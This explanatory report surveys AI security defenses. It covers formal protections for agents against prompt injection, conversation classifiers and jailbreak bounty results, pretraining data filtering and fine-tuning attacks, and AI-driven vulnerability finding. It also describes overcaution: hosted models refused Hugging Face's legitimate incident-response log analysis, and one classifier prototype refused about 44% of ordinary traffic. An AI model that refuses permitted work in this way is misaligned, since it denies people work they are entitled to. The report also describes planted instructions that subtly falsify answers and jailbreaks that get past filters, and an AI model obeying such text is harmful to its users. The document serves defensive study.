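A program called Isabelle checked all these proofs, which AI models helped generate. They run to about 31,600 lines and cover 25 small example agents. The results apply to a real product only if it meets the proofs' assumptions, including that every tool call is checked against the rules and that no planted text remains in the agent's memory from an earlier session. They also don't cover mistakes by the planner or attacks that make an agent do damage without leaking anything. An agent that blocks every action counts as secure by this definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

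### Who writes the policy

The guarantee depends on the quality of the policies, which users have to specify and keep up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has enough trouble thinking through such rules himself, and hopes for good default settings. In an office, an administrator could allow email to colleagues and require approval for everyone else. An email to Bob would then go through without approval if he works there, but would need approval if he is a new client.

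Someone also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues could infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though someone may have shared it more widely since. For trust, they marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark's attacks had used that kind of field. A real company would have to decide, for example, whether to trust notes that a contractor can edit. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a detector approves it, but they warn against this because it would weaken the guarantee. A planted instruction that the detector missed would then have the same authority as the user's text.

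Some requirements can't be enforced by checking one action at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose assistant must open a ticket for each incident and resolve or escalate it before finishing. The assistant breaks this rule by leaving out a step, so no single tool call violates it. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by turning the plan into a diagram of possible states and checking every path through it before the assistant acts. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets that path as feedback and tries again. The check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

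A policy also has to cover the actions that attacks use. *INFUSE* (2026) describes a rule, adapted and simplified from CaMeL, that controlled which commands an agent could run on a computer. The rule left the attack success rate about the same, while a model trained to resist injection did measurably better. One likely reason is that a single command can do many things, so a rule that separates good commands from bad ones is much harder to write than a rule about who may receive an email.

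### When untrusted text has to steer the agent

Sending a document to Bob always takes the same steps, whatever the notes contain, but the steps for other requests depend on what the assistant reads. If a user asks an assistant to do everything due today on a shared to-do list, it can't plan its actions without reading the list. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve opening a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. To the agent, a bill to pay looks much the same as a planted order to pay someone.

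FIDES can allow an attacker a little influence over the assistant. If the user asks the assistant to check for a meeting request and create a calendar event, the quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. The attacker controls at most one bit, which is enough to trigger an unwanted event but not to choose a new action. The same approach works when the quarantined model chooses from a short list of permitted tasks, but it doesn't help with an open-ended to-do list.

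Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to protect, because the correct click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance with branches for the situations it might meet. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of the best undefended models, and planted text could not add actions to the plan.

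It could still influence which existing branch the agent took, such as one that led to a malicious website. Labels and policies protect less here than in email, because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect that any defense against this problem will have to be probabilistic.

### Work left for detectors

Fixed rules control what an agent does but not whether its answers are true. A planted instruction might make the quarantined model return an empty summary or change a date without breaking any policy. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, has the same limit. It turns off some tools and lets ChatGPT browse only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry the user's data to an attacker (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels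 in ChatGPT*). Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that planted text in those copies could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". Lockdown Mode also removes some useful features, and OpenAI says most people don't need it.

Learned defenses are weak at catching false content in practice, though they could in principle do it because they process what the text means. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested planted instructions that make only a small change to a correct answer, such as moving a workshop from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. The attackers had three tries per case. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, followed ordinary planted instructions in 3.2% of cases, but in 36.7% it accepted changes that made the answer wrong. Detectors have the same difficulty, because a wrong time looks like any other time. Comparing the answer with a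 second, trusted source would be a better check where one exists.

Detectors are more useful where a fixed rule limits the damage from their mistakes. They can warn a user who is about to approve an email, or screen text for an agent whose tasks are too open-ended for a complete policy. In *DefenseComposer*, pairs of text defenses let through an average of 7.1% of attacks, while pairs that combined a text defense with a limit on actions let through 1.7%. But adding layers blocks more legitimate work. One stack of four defenses stopped every attack in the test but let the agent complete only 5% of the harmless tasks.

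## Conversation filters and filtered training data

Unlike a prompt injection, which a stranger plants to attack an honest user, misuse comes from the user, who might ask the model directly for help with a chemical or biological weapon. Fixed limits on an agent's tools do little against this, because the harm comes from the answer itself. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals. Developers can add a classifier that checks each conversation and stops the dangerous ones. They can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model can reveal much less.

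### Why a word list fails

The simplest filter would block any message containing a word from a list. It would take almost no compute to run, and anyone could check it completely. But weapons research and medicine share much of their vocabulary. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

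In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how often a list is wrong. They flagged any training document that contained at least two terms related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". In the set used for the last phase of training, 9.36% of documents were flagged. A classifier then labelled nearly half of the flagged documents harmless and rejected the rest, which made up 4.96% of the set.

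A list also misses a lot, because users can ask the same question in another language or without naming the substance. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest listing what is allowed instead, but nobody can list every acceptable question to a general-purpose assistant. The filter therefore has to process the meaning of a conversation.

### Written rules, examples and retraining

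Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a way to train such filters at Anthropic. It starts with a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with purifying restricted chemicals. The training then works as a loop:

1. Staff write or revise the rules.
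2. An AI model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes example questions and answers for each category.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. In automated red-teaming, a model receives descriptions of known attacks and generates new ones, which also become training examples.
5. Engineers train the classifiers on all of this, together with ordinary harmless conversations that help to limit false positives.
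6. Testers attack the result, and what they find goes into the next round.

In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's message. A second scored the answer token by token as the model produced it and could stop it partway.

The loop makes this an adaptive defense, although each classifier stays fixed between rounds. Staff can read the rules and extend them to a new danger without inventing a new method, but they can't check the classifier completely. Writing good rules also takes specialist knowledge. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on its nuclear-weapons classifier.

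### Results of the 2025 version

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. As an illustration, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. For a process with ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, if the steps were independent. But with a universal jailbreak, an attacker who gets one answer will probably get the rest.

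Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No attack they reported got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test showed only that a filter too strict for practical use could resist these attacks. One report looked like a full success until Anthropic traced it to a bug in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged an answer.

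A second version was practical to use. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test with 10,000 computer-generated prompts. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

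In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind by trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 experienced participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the test could not show how much retraining them during the week would have helped.

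### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that assesses each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless by itself and still be dangerous in context. The new classifier roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities but cost 50% more to run.

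To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It costs about a third as much per exchange and passes on about 10% of exchanges to the larger one. The total cost is therefore

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

of running the larger classifier on everything. The small classifier can afford many false positives, because flagging an exchange only leads to a second check and not to a refusal.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screened all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combined both scores.

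The table compares the four designs. A serious hole is an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
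| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computing when it guards Claude Opus 4. Refusals fell by about a third in a like-for-like comparison, from 0.073% with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt copy of the older design to 0.05% with the new system. The post also reports an 87% drop, which is measured from the 0.38% figure published in 2025.

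The evidence for greater robustness is also weaker than it appears in the table. Testers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious hole. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. Even at that rate, if the attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No tester in the program found a universal jailbreak, but none had found one in the two-classifier design either, and experts outside the program later found some with great effort and automated tools. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too.

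Two other findings suggest that the defense is stronger than the number of known vulnerabilities implies. First, jailbreaks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but 32% and 49% under two of the attacks, so an attacker who gets through may receive poor advice. However, the two scores differ enough that an attack that reduces capability less probably exists. Second, the errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, so adding the probe to a classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second classifier did.

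### Broader filters for stronger models

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send almost all biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic no longer thought it was enough to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biology and the company worried about well-resourced attackers who can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Anthropic said that these classifiers, together with the filters for hacking and for attempts to copy the model, affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

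Blocking a whole subject requires much less understanding than separating harmful from harmless biology. Anthropic thus made the filter more robust by making it cruder, and legitimate biologists lost access to the stronger model. In August the company rewrote the rules with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to a weaker model about 85% less often, but questions in professional virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent there.

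Anthropic retrained the hacking filter more quickly. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though that figure is for an attack Anthropic already knew about. Before launch, a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test.

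Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can detect attackers before they use one at scale. This goal resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor, but the company can measure the difficulty only by having people try to find jailbreaks.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. If developers remove documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, a jailbreak can extract little about it. This filtering is a fixed safeguard because the model's lack of knowledge doesn't depend on how someone words a question.

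O'Brien and colleagues tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. An AI model compiled the word list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few listed terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labeled, could assess the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

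O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on data filtered by the word list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase. They trained another on data that was also filtered by the classifier in the final phase. Both models scored much lower on questions about the sensitive material than an unfiltered model. They did no better than chance when the test hid the answer choices to prevent guessing by comparison. Scores on general subjects didn't noticeably fall, although the researchers caution that removing so much text may have effects their tests didn't detect.

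So a word list that would be hopeless for filtering conversations was adequate for filtering training data. One reason is that wrongly discarding one biology article among millions of sources does less harm than wrongly refusing a question, which stops a person's work. Also, most of the people who wrote the text weren't trying to get past a filter. An attacker could plant disguised documents on the web, but would need to plant enough of them before training.

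Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on questions related to weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, which was low to begin with. Adding a list of dangerous names to a trained classifier brought no consistent benefit. The classifier that scored best on computer-generated test documents did not help as a second check on the real data. Results on artificial examples can therefore be misleading, which is also a concern for conversation filters trained on such examples.

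Filtering training data seems to work for precise facts but not for general behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to jailbreak. Toxicity doesn't require rare knowledge, and a model may need to see harmful behavior to learn to avoid it.

### Open weights and later training

Filtered training data matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* post points out that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only where the developer controls access. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the conversation filter, and the developer cannot see their prompts or recall the copies.

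They can also fine-tune the model, training it further on text of their choice. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning undo most safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, lasting more than ten times as long as the best alternatives. They also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of further training meant to scramble how a model processes harmful text.

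This margin is small in computing terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred training steps can afford to run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests, and it covers only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. It is unknown how much actually dangerous text an attacker would need.

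The main limit of filtering was that models could still understand facts they had not learned in training if the prompt contained them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use information in the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

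How serious this is depends on what the model adds. If an attacker has already found the right passage, a weak model that repeats it gives little help. A stronger model could explain the passage, combine it with others and suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment. O'Brien later wrote that "data filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety" and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not as models become more capable. A more capable model needs fewer of the facts that filtering removes.

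### Follow-up work in 2026

Filtering training data seems to be more effective for larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This preserved more harmless knowledge for the same reduction in medical knowledge. The effect of filtering grew with model size, and their largest filtered models knew about as much medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The filtered models could still learn afterward how to respond appropriately to medical questions.

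Filtering also removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with the research company AE Studio. During training, only a separate group of artificial neurons can learn from text on a sensitive subject such as virology. The developer can later delete that group or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model, because each group can be either kept or deleted. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering, including at resisting fine-tuning. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do in practice. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general science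 for either method to separate.

Developers do not yet routinely filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters that removed personal data and sexual content from the training text, but leaves filtering for individual harms to future work.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

False positives are not spread evenly, so an average refusal rate of 0.05% understates the effect on some users. Most people never ask about anything close to what a filter blocks. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and people whose whole job resembles an attack may be refused at almost every step.

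This happened in July 2026 to the security team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into its systems. The team wanted AI to help reconstruct the intruders' actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the team first tried leading models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

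The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused. Anthropic, for one, lists log analysis and incident response among the harmless uses that its hacking classifiers are not meant to block. It still expects some false positives because it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably safe, as a safety margin. If the providers that refused had a similar policy, the refusals were errors on individual requests, not the policy's intended result.

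Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security." Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that defenders need open models because attackers don't respect guardrails. But his business depends on open models, and Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." The refusals do not seem to have affected the outcome much, because a capable alternative was available. A smaller organization without its own hardware might have lost far more time.

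The episode also shows a drawback of filtering knowledge out of open models. GLM-5.2 was useful because it could interpret attack commands. A model with no knowledge of hacking would not have refused, but it might not have been able to help either.

### Verified access for defenders

When an attacker and a defender send the same text, no filter that reads only the text can tell them apart, so developers have begun to check who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program reduces classifier refusals for vetted defenders. It still prohibits stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and unauthorized testing. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. Anthropic offers selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted. Anthropic also has a verification program for life scientists.

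Checking identity is easier than inferring intent from a message, and it lets a developer keep the public filter strict with less disruption to legitimate experts. Verified access is an exception to that filter, so its security depends on the vetting and on how well users protect their accounts. An attacker who takes over a defender's account gets the defender's permissions, which is a good reason to require security keys for such accounts. The developer can still monitor what verified users do, which it cannot do with an open-weight model.

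OpenAI states that the program does not remove all refusals for approved users, and that malware analysis and reverse engineering may require a more specialized level of access. A company also has to apply before it needs the help. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organization SANS, co-wrote a post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident. He advises defenders to test an open-weight model in advance and run it themselves, rather than treat an exception process as their fallback.

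## Finding software flaws with AI or ruling them out by design

Much of the security work that conversation filters can block involves searching for flaws in a company's own software. An attacker who finds such a flaw first may be able to steal data or take over the machine. Defenders can try to find and fix flaws before attackers use them, though both sides now have AI. They can also build the software so that a whole class of flaw can't occur.

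### Search, confirm, patch and test

AI systems that repair software usually work in four stages:

1. Search for possible flaws. One method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. Language models can also read the code and list suspicious places.
2. Confirm each flaw by building an input that makes the program misbehave, then running it.
3. Patch the flaw. A model looks for the cause and rewrites that part of the code.
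4. Test the patch. The system rebuilds the program, checks that the input no longer causes trouble, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works.

Confirming a flaw is unusually reliable because it depends on whether the program crashes rather than on a model's opinion. Testing a patch is harder because the patch may block one bad input without fixing the underlying mistake, and a project's tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to test.

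### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how it worked. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, and each received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models. Their systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code, and contained 63 known flaws. The organizers had written most of these flaws so that models couldn't recall them from training.

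The scoring rewarded work that saves developers time. A patch earned up to six points, but an input that only proved a flaw existed earned at most two. A system lost 13% of its points on a challenge if only 40% of its submissions for it were correct.

Together, the teams found 54 of the known flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), though DARPA's slides from the final count 70 planted flaws, which lowers the percentages to 77% and 61%. DARPA puts the semifinal figures a year earlier at 37% found and 25% patched. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. All these figures combine the results of seven teams, and each system alone did less well.

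DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of $152 per successful task, but a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a set of linked findings. The teams spent a total of $359,000 and patched 54 different flaws, including the real ones, or about $6,600 per flaw. Several teams often patched the same flaw, so one good system on its own would probably cost less. Either figure compares well with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* puts these at hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

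Reliability accounted for most of the difference between the teams. The winner scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working throughout. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the winner's rivals, and a third rival's main scheduling computer ran out of memory. Only 31.7% and 23.3% of two teams' patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues trace most of the bad ones to bursts of submissions on a few challenges. Bad patches lose points in a competition, but a volunteer who maintains a real project would have to read every one.

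### Frontier models and critical software in 2026

Models have become much better at this since the final. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with a limited account take full control of a machine, and that it generated patches for them. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the system examined 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 in isolated environments, including some less serious ones. The article puts the average cost at $1,279 per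 exploitable flaw.

In July, an earlier OpenAI model had found 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by almost 60% over the next three months, even while developers were fixing the kernel. This helps defenders who can pay for the search, but an attacker with a similar model would pay similar prices and might need only one flaw.

The Linux run followed a broader OpenAI program called Daybreak, which gives defenders access to models and tools for security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a June expansion meant to go beyond finding flaws and automate the whole repair. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidized access. One part of the program, Patch the Planet, helps open-source maintainers. OpenAI runs it with Trail of Bits, whose system came second in the AI Cyber Challenge. Security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers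 see them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that a first five-day sprint identified hundreds of potential issues and led to dozens of accepted fixes.

Serious flaws in widely used software can take much longer to deal with. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif identified one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently discovered the same problems. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaws at about the same time, attackers may be able to find them too.

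### Repairs lag behind discoveries

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the rest of the process. After OpenAI's ten-day Linux run and analysis, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, or about 6%. Another 43 patches were in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299 more flaws. The Linux community did some of this work itself. Leong (2026) notes in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* that the system's patches were only candidates for people to review.

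TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen to nearly 2,000, from about 500 for several years. With a new release every nine or ten weeks, that is about 30 fixes a day. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". In November the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, suggested that the surge might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The number of fixes should eventually fall if the stock of old flaws is finite, but OpenAI's stronger model found more than five times as many flaws as its predecessor, so a lull may last only until the next model is released.

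An accepted patch protects a system only after its operator installs it. Some operators never do, and a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. A defender who relies on fixing flaws before attackers exploit them therefore needs every stage to be fast, including those that depend on other organizations.

### What a memory-safe language rules out

In C and C++, programmers have to manage memory themselves. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a name but receives 20. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last four bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name, and an attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to change what the program does. A related mistake is to keep using memory after the program has released it for reuse.

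A memory-safe language prevents both mistakes. It checks that each access stays inside the space set aside. To prevent use after release, Java tracks which memory the running program still needs, and Rust's compiler rejects code that could make the mistake. The same checks apply to every input, so a more capable attacker gains nothing by choosing the 20 bytes more cleverly.

Memory-safe programs can still have other kinds of flaws, such as letting any user read any file. Of the 63 known flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge, 23 were in Java, a memory-safe language, as were 12 of the 18 real ones. Rust also lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. Memory errors can occur in these sections, but reviewers know to look for them there.

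### Android's experience

Google has been writing more of Android in memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, report that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, puts the share below 20%. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share didn't fall over that period just because other flaws increased.

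Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Flaws are most common in new code, because people gradually find and fix the flaws in older code. Vander Stoep and Rebert cite estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Writing only the new parts in a safe language therefore removed most of the problem with a fraction of the work of a full rewrite.

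Android isn't a controlled experiment, since Google also improved its testing and other protections over the same years, but the difference between the languages is very large. Vander Stoep counts one potential memory-safety vulnerability, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines of Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Researchers have had less time to examine the newer Rust code, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

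Replacing the most exposed old code may be more worthwhile now than it was in 2024. Old code seemed safe partly because people had stopped finding flaws in it, but AI models are now finding flaws that people missed for decades.

### The seL4 proof

Formal verification can rule out far more than memory errors. It uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program must do. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls which programs can use which memory and how they communicate. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code can behave only in ways the specification allows, which excludes crashes and memory errors. While working on the proof, they found 144 defects that earlier testing had missed.

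Later proofs showed that seL4 prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. On some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the proofs still assume that:

- the processor and other hardware work as described
- the small amount of hand-written assembly code is correct
- the code that starts the machine sets everything up properly.

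They also don't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations, or flaws in the programs that run on top of seL4. If an attacker takes over an email program that has permission to read a user's messages, the attacker can read them too. But seL4 will stop the attacker from reaching programs that the email program has no permission to touch.

DARPA tested this kind of separation on an unmanned helicopter. A team of attackers started with control of one part of its computer system but couldn't break out to disrupt the flight. For the properties it covers, the proof is stronger evidence than any such test because it applies to every input, including those no team tried.

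Verified software is rare because proofs take so much work. The original seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, while its proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. At the same rate, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years. Engineers therefore usually verify one small component and use it to confine everything else. Like Anderson's reference monitor, seL4 is useful because it is small enough to check and other programs have to go through it.

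### AI as prover and translator

AI could make proofs much easier to produce, and even an unreliable model can write them safely because a proof checker applies fixed rules to each step and rejects any proof with a gap, regardless of who wrote it. Dongol's proofs about AI agents relied on such a checker.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the code met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in a verification system for Rust and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The programs were mostly small, but current models are much stronger.

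*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a larger example, in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. That requirement fits in a sentence, so people can easily check that it's what they want. But nobody has a complete specification of a web browser, and a proof checker can't detect whether a specification leaves out something important. As AI takes over writing proofs, people will probably need to spend more of their time on specifications.

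Translating old C code into Rust requires less than a full proof. Mechanical tools have done it for years, but they tend to preserve C's unsafe operations, so their output lacks much of Rust's usual safety. DARPA started the TRACTOR program to automate translation into the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write. *Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, used language models to translate a compression program of about 3,000 lines into safe Rust.

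If a model makes a mistake while translating an old program into safe Rust, the compiler's rules still prevent memory errors, but the new program may give wrong answers. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but they can't try every input. The old program may also have quirks that other software depends on. For critical code, a proof that the two versions behave alike would be better than tests.

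This approach combines adaptive and fixed methods. A model searches for a translation or proof, perhaps failing many times, and a fixed checker accepts only a result that follows the rules. Once a class of flaws is gone, attackers can't bring it back, even with better models. Removing one takes years in large systems, though, and their owners have to keep patching the old code until then.

### Rushed patches and ordinary practice

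Patching software as fast as AI finds flaws can itself cause failures. In November 2026, outages affected Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe organizations racing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can cause new glitches. According to their Associated Press report, the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays reports that banks blamed the same cause. The government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or the work of criminals. The explanation for the NSA's outage is plausible, but an official's statement is weaker evidence than a technical account of the failure, and this one covers only the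 NSA's outage.

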